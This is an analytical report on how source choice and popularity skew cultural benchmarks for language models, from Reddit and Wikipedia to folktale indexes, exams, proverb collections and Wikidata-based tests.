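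A program that takes the most frequent answer in these posts will put "crickets" in the answer key. The benchmark then makes the town's customs look strange and, as with the visitor's guidebook, a model that learned from the same posts is marked correct when it repeats the mistake.

Wikidata editors have recorded a sexual orientation for only 0.23% of people, and 75.5% of those people are not heterosexual. If the true non-heterosexual share among people in Wikidata were the 12% found in surveys, the formula implies that editors would be about 23 times as likely to record the orientation of a non-heterosexual person as that of a heterosexual person. A reader who treated the recorded entries as representative would conclude that most notable people are gay or bisexual, while one who assumed that everyone else was heterosexual would put that share at 0.15%, which is far too low.

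The same bias probably affects advice forums and short-video sites, which some researchers use to collect social norms. People ask for advice when something has gone wrong or they disagree about what is polite, so uneventful weddings and dinners produce few posts. Video makers have a reason to film customs that will surprise viewers. The resulting collections can describe each custom accurately and still misrepresent which ones are common. This matters most for items that ask what people usually do, and much less for an item about the date of a festival.

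Researchers can add to the problem by selecting whatever best distinguishes one group from another. Caplan and colleagues had a language model suggest over 23,000 ways two groups might use different words on the same topic. Suggestions with stronger support in the data tended to be more obvious (a rank correlation of 0.32). One of these was that Catholics discussing health care use words such as "bishop" and "catechism" more than Black users do. A cultural benchmark that keeps only the most distinctive items will lean towards such obvious markers and leave out most of what people in the group do every day.

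### How strong is the evidence of platform bias?

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) checked 20 hand-picked benchmarks for six faults. One is platform bias, or reliance on sites such as Reddit, X and Wikipedia, whose users they describe as mostly Western, male, urban and digitally literate. The others are treating countries as cultures, letting a few annotators stand for a whole group, reducing moral judgement to survey scales, assuming that members of a culture agree, and removing context. Their table marks platform bias in 20 of its 21 rows, reliance on a few annotators in 16, and each of the other faults in four to seven.

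AlKhamissi and colleagues based their marks for platform bias on a qualitative reading of each benchmark and did not measure any change in a model's score. The marks therefore don't show that platform bias has distorted nearly every cultural benchmark, or how far and in which direction a better source would move a regional gap. The researchers also state that their selection is not statistically representative, so 20 out of 21 is not an estimate for the field.

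Some marks are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge, has one for platform bias, although the paper commends its "community-informed data". CulturalBench has one too, although people wrote and verified its questions in response to the field's dependence on sources like Wikipedia. Contributors recruited online may well be more urban and better connected than their neighbours, but that is a different concern from copying Reddit posts, and the paper uses the same tick for both.

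The table has smaller problems as well. The text lists LLM-GLOBE among the benchmarks that rely on a few annotators, and BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, among those that remove context, but the table marks neither for those faults. In the October 2025 preprint, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) also seem to have left BBQ unmarked for platform bias while naming it in the text, which would make the count 19 of 21. Another row, CoCo-LM, appears not to be a benchmark, since the paper attributes it to Meng and colleagues (2021), whose COCO-LM is a method for training language models. Without that row, the table has the stated 20 entries, and the published version marks 19 of them.

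These errors do little to weaken the paper's main argument, which comes from anthropology. AlKhamissi and colleagues draw on Daniel Miller and Heather Horst, who study digital life through long-term fieldwork. On this view, a platform helps produce what people do on it. Its design and users affect who gets noticed, and can make differences between groups look sharper than they are elsewhere. A researcher who treats posts as a direct record of offline life overlooks the context that gave the posts their meaning.

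If that is right, recruiting a more representative set of users would solve only part of the problem. Even if Reddit's users matched the world's population in age, sex and country, they would still be writing under pseudonyms, for strangers who vote on each post, in forums with their own rules and jokes. In the data from Caplan and colleagues, the same people wrote very differently from one topic to another, which fits this argument.

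The argument is stronger for some items than for others. A rice cake is wrapped the same way whether someone describes it on a forum or at home, but an opinion about a rude guest may differ between the two. Online life is also part of many people's culture, and there is some reason to test a model that will answer questions on the internet on how people behave there. The problem arises when researchers build a benchmark from forum material and present the score as a measure of knowledge about a country.

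## What skews do printed collections, textbooks and exams carry?

Benchmark builders can take their material from books instead of Wikipedia and Reddit, but several people have already shaped which proverbs and folktales appear in print. A collector decides whom to visit, a villager decides what to tell a stranger, and an editor leaves out whatever seems vulgar or dull. Decades later, somebody decides which of the surviving books to scan. The text also keeps the wording and opinions of its time. For textbooks and exams, a government usually decides what people should learn.

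### Whom the collectors listened to

Folklorists have measured some of these effects in their own archives. Järv (2005), in *The Gender of the Heroes, Storytellers and Collectors of Estonian Fairy Tales*, examined 5,550 tales from 1816 to 1990. Women told 2,188 of them and men told 1,153; the records do not establish the teller's sex for the rest. Among tales with a known teller and collector, men told 71% of those from before 1919 but 25% of the later ones.

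Over the whole period, male collectors took 39.8% of their tales from men and female collectors 23.6%. This is weak evidence that men preferred to listen to men, because most of the 16-point gap comes from when the tales were collected. Nearly all the early collectors were men, and from 1919 onwards the two figures are 25.9% and 23.7%. The mix of items produced the false gap between regions A and B in the same way. It is harder to say whether the early collectors overlooked women, because female collectors contributed only four of the early tales in this comparison. Järv suggests that storytelling passed to women partly because fairy tales became children's reading, but does not rule out that early collectors thought women too unimportant to name.

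The choice of storyteller also affects what a collection contains. About 82% of the tales told by men had a male hero, compared with 63% of those told by women. An Estonian anthology from 1967 took 16 of its fairy tales from men and 7 from women. If those storytellers were typical, the skew would be small, with male heroes in about 76% of the anthology's tales, compared with 70% across the archive's tales with a known teller.

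Spoken and printed traditions also mix. Many Estonian versions of "Water of Life" show the influence of a story published by the writer Juhan Kunder, and storytellers may have learned "The Four Skilful Brothers" from the Brothers Grimm. A benchmark that labels such tales as Estonian oral tradition may partly test whether a model's training data included the Grimms' tales.

### What the folktale indexes leave out

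Folklorists use an international index of tale types to compare stories from different countries. The Finnish scholar Antti Aarne published the first version in 1910, the American Stith Thompson expanded it in 1928 and 1961, and the German Hans-Jörg Uther revised it in 2004 and 2024. Each entry has a number, a title, a plot summary and references to published versions of the tale. Thompson also compiled an index of motifs, which are smaller story elements such as a cruel mother-in-law.

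Folklorists have criticized both indexes. Lundell (1983), in *Folktale Heroines and the Type and Motif Indexes*, objected to how the titles treat heroines. As Järv recounts, her example was type 313, "The Girl as Helper in the Hero's Flight", in which the girl does most of the important things and the man has the supporting role. Uther's revision calls the type "The Magic Flight". If a benchmark builder used the old title to write a question about who the hero is, the answer key would list the man, and a model that correctly answered with the girl would be marked wrong.

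The American folklorist Alan Dundes considered the indexes among the most valuable tools of his profession, but he also accused Thompson of excessive prudery, which he regarded as a form of censorship. Uther (2024), in *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition*, acknowledges that the older index often described sexual content only as "obscene", so readers could not learn from it what happened in the tale. The 2004 revision made the sexual content explicit and corrected many summaries that had centred on male characters.

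The index documents only printed material, and Uther notes that its scheme suits northern European tales best. According to Folklore Fellows' *Classifying folktales*, Thompson had already conceded that, strictly speaking, it covered only Europe, West Asia and the lands their peoples settled. Many early collections from elsewhere were published in English, French or German, and their editors chose stories by their own standards. Some grouped tales by colonial borders, which put many separate traditions under the single label "India".

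As with the Cebuano Wikipedia, the number of entries is a poor guide to coverage. The index's list of regions and peoples has 60 entries for Europe, 75 for Asia, 53 for Africa and 34 for America, but Uther warns that small ethnic groups often seem to dominate the list while large areas such as India have no breakdown. He attributes this imbalance to the state of research, not to ethnocentrism. Even if he is right, a benchmark built from the index has the same imbalance.

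The rules for inclusion also favour widely shared stories. A type must have appeared among at least three ethnic groups or over a long period, and Uther removed types known from only one group when he had no further information about them. This makes sense for an international index, but a benchmark that drew its stories from it would contain few purely local tales. A model could therefore do well by recognising plots learned from European books, even if it didn't know the stories that only one community tells.

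### What benchmark builders remove or replace

Benchmark builders also edit the material they collect. For *ProverbEval*, Azime, Tonja and colleagues (2024) collected proverbs in four Ethiopian languages and English from books, websites and volunteers' knowledge. They removed every proverb that reinforced gender stereotypes or racial inequalities.

Removing offensive proverbs does little harm to the tests' main purpose, which is to measure how well models understand the languages. It also prevents a model's reluctance to discuss offensive material from being mistaken for poor comprehension. But the remaining proverbs no longer represent the whole tradition. If a fifth of the proverbs in one language demeaned women, compared with a twentieth in another, a researcher using the cleaned collections would find no difference between them. Researchers also can't use the tests to check whether a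 model gives such proverbs a kinder meaning than speakers do.

Software can do similar editing without anyone planning it. For *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) used GPT-4o and Wikipedia articles to generate questions about yokai, the supernatural beings of Japanese folklore. Some of the folktales contain harmful stories or views, yet the researchers removed only three questions as potentially inappropriate. They suspect that the model's safety training and the content filter of the service they used had kept such material out of the questions.

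Tsutsumi and Jinnai kept a question in their yokai benchmark only if a reference to an expert's work supported its answer. This is a sensible protection against errors on Wikipedia, but it also lets a few writers' books shape the answer key. Twenty authors have ten or more references each, and three of them, Kenji Murakami, Katsumi Tada and the manga artist Shigeru Mizuki, account for about half of that group's references. A villager who had heard a different version from a grandparent could therefore be marked wrong. But many Japanese people today know yokai mainly from manga and popular books, and Tsutsumi and Jinnai deliberately include that modern tradition.

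Fables have an even longer editorial history. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) gathered 709 fables and short stories, with Aesop as the main source, and asked models to choose the right moral from five options. They expect the collection to lean towards Western values, partly because fables with verified morals are easier to find in English. The test doesn't compare Western fables with others, so it can't produce a false gap between them, but readers may mistake a high score, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84.8%, for evidence that a model understands fables in general.

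Even within the Western tradition, the morals come from several periods. Aesop's fable of the wolf and the raven had no moral until the English translator Roger L'Estrange added one in 1692. Marcuzzo and colleagues kept many such later morals but replaced those that reflected outdated values. A moral in the answer key may therefore be what an ancient storyteller meant, what a seventeenth-century translator thought readers should learn, or what a research team found acceptable in 2025.

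### What textbooks and exams select

School history books show the effects of official selection. *Content Analysis of Textbooks via Natural Language Processing* (Lucy, Demszky and colleagues, 2020) used software to analyse 15 US history textbooks widely used in Texas schools between 2015 and 2017. The books rarely discussed Latino people, although about two in five Texans are Hispanic. Nearly all the famous people they mentioned most often were white men. More conservative counties tended to buy books that gave less space to women and Black people.

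Some of this imbalance exists because white men held most of the high offices that political history describes, but publishers and the state chose to focus mainly on politics. A test of American culture built from these books would have many questions about presidents and few about how Mexican American families in Texas lived. A model could score very well on it and still do poorly on questions about a large part of the Texas population.

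Exams narrow the selection further. *BRoverbs* (Almeida, Bonás and Santos, 2025) observes that benchmarks written originally in Portuguese rely heavily on social media posts or national exams, including Brazil's university entrance test and the bar exam for lawyers. INCLUDE-2.0 also relies mostly on exams. Exam questions have the advantages that specialists wrote and checked them for human candidates, usually in the local language, and that they cover things many people in the country had to study.

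An exam syllabus covers what a ministry or licensing body wants candidates to know. It usually favours the official language, the standard version of national history and the subjects that employers or universities value. Translated questions still follow the original syllabus. Global MMLU examined this problem in a widely translated American test.

The purpose of an exam excludes more material. Examiners need questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. If a share p of candidates answers a question correctly, the variance in their marks on it is

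variance = p × (1 − p)

The variance of scores on a question marked 0 or 1 is 0.25 when half the candidates are right, but only 0.0099 when 99% are. A question about what people eat at new year would be nearly useless for ranking candidates because almost everyone in the country knows the answer. Exams are therefore least likely to test knowledge that a whole community shares.

Countries also differ in which exams they publish. If a benchmark has only driving tests from one country and only bar exams from another, a model will probably score lower on the second country simply because bar exams are harder. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the same type of exam, if both countries have it and set it at a similar level.

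### WISDOM and its mixture of sources

*WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these proverb collections, draws 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties from books, websites and, where available, oral tradition. Native speakers wrote or checked an English explanation of each proverb's lesson.

The researchers then asked seven models to explain the proverbs. Native speakers rated each explanation for 310 of the proverbs from 1 (unusable) to 5 (flawless), and the team rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1. The table gives the average over all seven models for some of the varieties.

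| Variety | Proverbs | Stated source | Human-rated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,360 | Dictionaries, older collections, websites | 0.77 |
| English | 1,988 | Dictionaries, older collections, websites | 0.75 |
| Mandarin | 1,152 | One published collection | 0.67 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,116 | None | 0.65 |
| Syrian Arabic | 1,148 | One printed collection from Suwayda | 0.49 |
| Luxembourgish | 303 | Dictionaries, older collections, websites | 0.43 |
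| Palestinian Arabic | 5,650 | One resource from the publisher Hindawi | 0.38 |
| Mauritanian Arabic | 532 | A government cultural resource | 0.22 |
| Hindi | 747 | None | 0.17 |
| Kashmiri | 747 | None | 0.10 |

The average score for formal Arabic (Classical and Modern Standard Arabic together) was 0.62, while the regional averages for Arabic dialects were between 0.41 and 0.46. Chafik and colleagues conclude that models struggle with dialects and with languages that have little digital text.

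The scores fit that conclusion, but region and source change together. Four things can affect the score of a variety v:

score(v) = model's ability(v) + ease of source(v) + reviewer's generosity(v) + chance(v)

Each variety has one score, its own sources and reviewers who speak it. The Syrian proverbs all come from a book of expressions from Suwayda, a mostly Druze province in the far south. A score of 0.49 could mean that the models know little about Syrian proverbs, or that they know those of Damascus and Aleppo well but not those of Suwayda. The book may also contain unusually obscure sayings. No other Syrian source is available for comparison, so readers cannot tell from the published scores which of these explanations is correct.

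The size of a collection may matter too. Almeida and colleagues collected Brazilian proverbs from the top five results of three web searches and had 196 after removing duplicates. Lists like these mostly contain well-known sayings, while a book with thousands of entries must include many more rare ones. The three largest dialect collections in WISDOM, which are Palestinian, Yemeni and Moroccan Arabic, all score below the average for dialects, but the pattern is weak because the small Emirati and Mauritanian collections score even lower.

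Some comparisons do suggest model bias. Italian and Luxembourgish proverbs came from the same broad kinds of source, yet their scores differ by 0.34, probably because the models had far less Luxembourgish text to learn from. Egyptian Arabic, a dialect familiar across the Arab world from films and songs, scored slightly higher than formal Arabic. Both results suggest that the amount of available text matters more than whether a community lives in Europe or North Africa. However, the Luxembourgish proverbs may have come from a different mix of dictionaries and websites than the Italian ones, and WISDOM names no source for the Egyptian proverbs.

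Chance also limits what the human ratings can show. The 310 proverbs cover 31 groups, including one that mixes several countries of the Arabian Peninsula, which leaves about ten proverbs for each. If the scores of individual proverbs typically vary by 0.25, the standard error of a difference between two varieties is

√(2 × 0.25² ÷ 10) ≈ 0.11

On that assumption, gaps below about 0.22, such as the 0.10 gap between Syrian and Palestinian Arabic, could easily be due to the choice of proverbs. The averages also include three small open models that did badly overall. Gemini 3 Flash alone averaged 0.79 across all varieties, so the table may understate what the better models can do, especially in the low-scoring varieties.

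Researchers could separate some of these effects with the existing data. WISDOM records the source of a proverb where the collectors knew it, and several Gulf collections combine books, magazines and websites. Comparing a model's scores on printed and online proverbs in Kuwaiti Arabic would show how much the type of source matters within one region. For Syria, researchers would first have to collect proverbs from elsewhere in the country, either from another book or directly from speakers. Some projects already collect riddles directly by asking volunteers to write them.

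### Old spellings in the answer key

WISDOM also tests whether a model can supply an equivalent proverb in another language. The best model matched the answer key exactly only 1.4% of the time. This score may overstate the failure, because some of the expected answers come from old print. One Portuguese proverb, about being content with what God gives, has "hum" and "Deos" where people now write "um" and "Deus". A model that gave the same proverb in modern spelling would not match it.

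Small variations cause the same problem. For a Chinese proverb about not accepting unearned rewards, the answer key gives the French "On n'a rien pour rien", and Gemini 3 Flash answered "On n'a rien sans rien". Chafik and colleagues list this as a success in their discussion of examples, although the exact-match score would count it as wrong. They also report similarity measures, which allow for differences in wording, and the explanation ratings do not depend on exact spelling.

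### How far the annotators agree

A single native speaker initially annotated and validated each proverb in WISDOM. The team later checked agreement on nine varieties, using 100 examples of each. It reports both the percentage of matching answers and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators agreed fairly well on which proverbs were equivalent, with an average kappa of 0.76. They agreed less when sorting proverbs into 20 categories such as "Luck & Chance" or "Family, Love & Gender", where kappa averaged 0.52 and the labels matched 56% of the time. Many proverbs fit several categories. The best model's 35% accuracy on this task therefore looks less poor when compared with the annotators' 56% agreement than with 100%.

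The models averaged 45% on the Italian proverbs but only 16% on the Syrian ones. Ambiguous categories are unlikely to explain this gap, because the second annotator matched the first on 50% of the proverbs in each set. More likely causes are the models' weaker knowledge of Syrian Arabic or the obscurity of the Suwayda book.

Chafik and colleagues report no agreement figures for the human ratings of explanations, so readers can't tell whether Emirati Arabic scored 0.27 and neighbouring Omani Arabic 0.54 because one reviewer was stricter. Hindi and Kashmiri, the lowest-scoring varieties, were not among the nine in either agreement check.

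The Hindi result is especially suspect. On the sorting task, the seven models averaged 6.4% for Hindi and 7.0% for Kashmiri, while random guessing among 20 categories would give 5%. The average for every other variety was above 11%. Models may well know few Kashmiri proverbs, but Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and a large written literature, so near-random results are surprising even for weak models. If explanations and categories were attached to the wrong proverbs, the results would show the same pattern. The human ratings would also be lower, because the reviewers saw the reference explanation beside the models' answers. A Hindi speaker could check this by reading a few dozen entries.

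## Do models know less about some regions, or are the questions harder?

In WISDOM, the Syrian proverbs came from one provincial book and the Italian ones from dictionaries and websites, so a difference in scores could come from either the region or the source. Several studies avoid this problem by taking every region's questions from Wikipedia or Wikidata, but their results still differ. One finds that models favour English-speaking cultures, another that they know least about Africa and Asia, and a third finds no clear geographic pattern. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team handled popularity.

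### Which edition had the article first

*WikiOriginQA* assigns each subject to a culture by finding which of 342 Wikipedia language editions had an article on it first. This assumes that people document their own culture before others do. A hot spring that appeared first in the Japanese edition therefore counts as Japanese. GPT-5 wrote a question about each subject, with the article's title as the answer, and translated it into English so that a model's weak Georgian or Pashto would not lower its score.

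GPT-5 answered 65.0% of the English-origin questions correctly, but in the other eight languages its accuracy ranged from 11.5% for Georgian to 40.7% for Afrikaans. The team interprets the gap as bias towards English-speaking cultures, but acknowledges that the questions may differ in difficulty.

Of the English-origin subjects, 64.2% have an article in another language, the highest share of any group. The other groups range from 15.4% (Pashto) to 60.0% (Slovak). The English questions are therefore more often about widely known things. But this share is only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5 scored lower on the Slovak questions (28.9%) than on the Pashto ones (34.6%), though both sets are small, with 45 and 26 questions.

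The sorting rule may add to the difference. English Wikipedia is the oldest and largest edition, so it often had the first article on famous things from elsewhere. If the first article on Georgia's best-known dish was in English, the dish counts as English in origin and the Georgian set loses an easy item. The rule also puts some subjects in the wrong group. The team's ten random examples of English-origin subjects include the Huastec people of Mexico and a protein, and its ten Slovak examples include a Czech ice hockey team, two ancient Greeks and an Austrian's opera. The Japanese set is cleaner. The team checked it by hand and confirmed that 96 of the 108 questions concern Japan.

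The Japanese results also show how much the gap depends on such choices. Exact matching rejected 79 answers, 14 of which were right. For example, GPT-5 answered "Furo River", but the answer key had the literal translation, "Ageless River". The table compares GPT-5's 65% on the English-origin questions with five versions of its Japanese score.

| Japanese-origin questions | Accuracy | Gap to 65% |
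|---|---|---|
| All, in English | 27% | 38 points |
| All, in English, after the manual check | 40% | 25 points |
| All, in Japanese | 37% | 28 points |
| Those with an English article, in English | 52% | 13 points |
| Those with an English article, in Japanese | 68% | −3 points |

The last two rows are based on only 19 questions, so chance alone could easily produce a 13-point gap. They also favour the Japanese side, because every Japanese subject in them appears in at least two editions, while more than a third of the English-origin subjects appear in only one. Nobody rechecked the answers to the English questions, and if exact matching rejected some right answers there too, the 25-point gap in the second row probably errs in the other direction. The data are therefore consistent with a real gap of anywhere from zero to about 25 points.

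Not every model did better in English. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored 27% on the Pashto questions and 17% on the English ones. The smaller Qwen3-8B answered one of the 120 English questions correctly.

### Lists, rivers and earthquakes

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, tested models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the Bruno Mars songs that received nominations for a particular MTV award. Human annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables. The scoring program pairs each item in a model's list with an item in the answer key, and a second model judges whether the two match. The score combines precision, the share of the model's items that are correct, with recall, the share of the key's items that the model found:

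F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Models of every family and size did best on the Americas and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that training data under-represents Africa and Asia. They qualify this in their discussion of limitations, because all the questions are in English while facts about many countries exist mainly in local languages. They conclude that the regional gaps reflect both knowledge of a region and English-language coverage of it.

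The choice of questions could contribute too. About 78% of them are about the United States. Roughly 285 are about Africa, including 240 about Egypt or South Africa and three about Nigeria. Annotators were asked to pick popular subjects, but the guidelines didn't specify where they should be popular. One South African question is about which films won the Silwerskerm Award, a prize for Afrikaans cinema that is far less well known worldwide than the MTV awards.

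Scores also depend on the type and topic of the question. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5 on questions that ask for a plain list, but 24.9 on those that also ask for details about each item. Every model in the topic comparison scored highest on travel questions and lowest on lifestyle questions. The regional comparison doesn't adjust for type or topic, so a region with more of the hard questions will have a lower score for that reason alone.

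South America's high score is hard to explain by English-language coverage alone, because most writing about the continent is in Spanish and Portuguese. The score is based on only about 180 questions, 120 of them about Brazil, and the annotators may have chosen Brazilian subjects that are famous everywhere.

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, built a test that let them control the popularity of its subjects. They took 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models from Wikidata and asked three models to write about each one. Software then split the replies into individual claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

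They divided each class into three tiers, each with a third of that class's English Wikipedia page views in 2024. Just 81 rivers, including the Jordan and the Yangtze, got a third of all river page views, and nearly 41,000 others got the rest. The table gives GPT-5's scores in English.

| | Rivers | Disasters | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
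| Least viewed | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Africa | 0.55 | 0.78 | – |
| Americas | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Asia, Australia and Oceania | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Europe | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Braslavski and colleagues conclude that the models show no clear geographic bias. Scores differ between regions, by up to 17 points for rivers, but the ranking of regions changes from one class to the next. Africa ranks first on disasters, though based on only 18 of them, and Europe ranks last on rivers.

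The design sets the number of subjects in each popularity tier for a class as a whole, not within each region, so a region with more obscure rivers can still score lower. A different mix of tiers does not fully explain Europe's score of 0.45, which is below GPT-5's average for the least-viewed rivers across all regions. But the bottom tier is very broad, and Europe's rivers in it may be mostly small streams that almost nobody looks up.

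Most people would suspect the sample before concluding from the European result that models are biased against Europe. The same suspicion is reasonable when Africa comes last in a test that is just as loosely controlled.

The sample also excludes many poorly documented rivers. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, but only 17,783 have an English Wikipedia article that is more than a stub (a very short, unfinished entry). Braslavski and colleagues left out the stubs because they could not check claims about those rivers. If models are especially weak on African rivers that English Wikipedia barely covers, this test cannot detect it.

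### How far the two results conflict

ListQA and RiDiC differ too much for either to refute the other. ListQA covers awards, sport, politics and food, and gives no credit for a right answer that the model leaves out. RiDiC covers rivers, earthquakes and cars, most of which people wouldn't call culture. A model could describe the Niger River accurately but answer almost no questions about Nigerian film prizes correctly. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models, while Braslavski and colleagues tested GPT-5 and two small open models.

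RiDiC measures only precision, so a model can score well on a region by making a few safe statements about it. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured both precision and recall by asking 20 models to state everything they knew about a random set of Wikipedia subjects. The reference texts supported 92.8% of GPT-5 Nano's statements, but those statements covered only 8.9% of the facts in the reference set. If a model knew ten facts about each American river and two about each African one, and stated only those, its precision would be perfect for both.

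Recall can also understate what a model knows, because the model may omit facts it could have given. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training makes it less likely to discuss individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 subjects blank at its lowest reasoning setting and 15 at its highest. If models withhold more facts about people from some countries than from others, a test like ListQA will count those omissions as ignorance.

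### People with matching popularity

Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026), in *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, matched popularity within each group. They selected dead politicians, writers, actors and other creators who had used one of nine languages, and measured each person's popularity by the number of Wikipedia editions with an article on them. They then divided the people into bands five editions wide. From each band b they took the same number of people for every language:

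n(b) = the smallest number of people that any of the nine languages has in band b

This left 231 people per language. The test, WILA-PopQA, has questions about each person's date of birth, place of birth, citizenship and occupation, in all nine languages.

Averaged over twelve open models, scores were highest for Hindi speakers on citizenship and for Chinese speakers on place of birth, rather than for English speakers. Arabic speakers had the lowest scores on every question. For most properties, the language of the question affected scores more than the group did, and asking in a person's own language did not reliably raise them. In WikiOriginQA, by contrast, GPT-5 gained ten points when the Japanese questions were in Japanese.

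Among these studies, this is the strongest evidence that popularity accounts for much of the usual English advantage. The evidence is indirect because Iferroudjene and colleagues give results only for the matched people, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was before matching. The models are also small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Matching also changed whom the groups represent. It kept 87% of the Chinese speakers who met the other conditions but under 4% of the English speakers, leaving 231 people in each group. Everyone in the test has articles in at least nine editions and complete labels in all nine languages. Because these people are documented internationally, a model may perform much better on them than on people known only in their own countries.

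The low scores for Arabic speakers could have several causes. Iferroudjene and colleagues point to the make-up of the training data, but they cannot measure it because not all developers publish the relevant figures. The amount of text about each person may also differ greatly, even between two people who each have articles in 15 editions, since an article can run to three lines or thirty pages.

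Some of the questions about Arabic speakers may be harder. A model can often guess citizenship from a name, and "India" will usually be right for a Hindi speaker, but Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries. Guessing the country also helps on place of birth, where a wrong city in the right country gets 80% of the credit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because models also scored lowest on Arabic speakers' occupations.

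### Spain and Latin America

Comparing places that share a language removes one of these complications. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with LatamQA, a set of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about Latin America, and a similar set about Spain. They started from Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile", followed their subcategories, and had a language model write a question about each relevant article.

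All nine models that Karmim and colleagues tested did better on Spain when the questions were in Spanish. The gap ranged from 2.2 points for Mistral-large (85.4% and 87.6%) to 10.3 points for Qwen2.5-14B (68.8% and 79.1%). They conclude that models serve already more visible cultures better, even with the language held constant.

But the program followed subcategories down five levels for Latin America and only three for Spain, because Spain had many more articles to begin with. Deeper subcategories tend to cover narrower subjects, so the Latin American questions are probably more obscure. Spain's set also has a larger share of questions about food. Karmim and colleagues did not control for popularity, and such a difference in difficulty could account for a gap of a few points.

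If models score lower on Latin America than on Spain mainly because they were trained on too little Latin American text, a model adapted to the region should have a smaller gap. PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0% on Latin America and 86.9% on Spain. Its gap of 4.9 points is smaller than those of six of the other eight models, but Mistral-medium and Mistral-large, which don't specialise in the region, had even smaller gaps. This is weak evidence either way, because PatagonIA may have learned little about Mexico or Cuba, and Karmim and colleagues had little information about how its developers built it.

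The gap varies between models that answered the same questions. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1-8B had similar scores on Latin America, at 71.6% and 69.2%, but their gaps were 9.4 and 6.8 points. This variation suggests that question difficulty is not the only cause of the gap, but it does not prove bias, because harder questions may affect some models more than others.

### Famous wrong answers

In a multiple-choice test, the popularity of the wrong options matters too. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect with a benchmark called PopMCQ, which keeps each question and its right answer fixed and changes only the three wrong options. GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers for each question, and a fixed rule selected from these based on Wikipedia page views. The wrong options are all more popular than the right answer in one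 version and all less popular in another.

On one set of 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with randomly chosen wrong options, 58.7% with popular ones and 67.3% with obscure ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. The models' knowledge was the same in every version, so changing the wrong options alone moved each model's score by about nine points. That difference is as large as most of the score gaps between Spain and Latin America.

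Some small models instead scored higher when the wrong options became more popular. Llama 3 8B rose from 44.9% to 45.5%, and Gemma 2 9B from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name with little connection to the question can be easier to rule out than a plausible local one.

The changes in accuracy are better evidence than their more dramatic figures. They report that, on questions a model could answer without options, 99.8% of errors in the popular version were choices more popular than the right answer. But every wrong option in that version is more popular, so almost any error would count. The strong correlation they report there between popular choices and wrong answers has the same problem.

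A regional comparison therefore needs to match how famous the wrong options are, as well as the subjects of the questions. Suppose a question about a small Bolivian town offers La Paz, Lima and Buenos Aires as the wrong options, while a question about a small Spanish town offers three other small towns. Even if the two right answers are equally obscure, a model that tends to pick famous names will do worse on the Bolivian question. LatamQA's wrong options were written by a language model instructed to make them plausible, and Karmim and colleagues did not check whether they were equally famous for both regions.

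### Common words that are also names

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that models do better on things that appear more often in their training data, as matching on popularity assumes, but only up to a point. In both Arabic and English, models did best on names and other entities that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times, and worse on both rarer and more frequent ones. The paper estimated these frequencies from a public collection of web text, with about 1 billion lines in Arabic and 3.1 billion in English, because developers of the leading multilingual models keep their training data private.

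The researchers attribute part of the problem in Arabic to words with several meanings. Amal is both a woman's name and the ordinary word for hope, and Arabic script has no capital letters to distinguish the two. The researchers also examine tokenisation, the way a model splits text into pieces before processing it. A very common word may become a single piece that represents all its meanings.

The models had to find each answer in a passage they were given, so a failure suggests that they had trouble recognising a name as a name. It does not show that they had never learned a fact. Even if a team matched Arab and Western names perfectly by frequency, it could still find a gap, and more text about Arab culture might not close it.

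The finding also shows a weakness in using frequency to measure popularity. "Amal" is the Arabic word for hope, so a program that counts it includes every mention of hope and makes people with that name look much better documented than they are. Some of the model's apparent trouble with frequent names may come from having little training data about the people who have them.

### Is popularity a confound or a cause?

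Controlling for popularity, which this report has mostly recommended so far, can hide the bias that researchers want to measure. A model has less to learn from when a subject is thinly documented, so low popularity may be how the model comes to treat a community worse. If so, a researcher who compares only equally popular subjects removes the effect they set out to measure and reports that the model is fair.

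Economists face the same choice when they measure pay gaps. Comparing men and women in the same posts shows whether employers pay them unequally for the same work. But if women earn less partly because employers keep them out of senior posts, the comparison will miss that part of the problem.

Nearly everyone in Vietnam knows the dong leaf used to wrap the rice cake, as nearly everyone in Britain knows Christmas crackers, so a Vietnamese user would reasonably expect a model to answer questions about it. A comparison by worldwide popularity instead pairs the leaf with the British pudding cloth.

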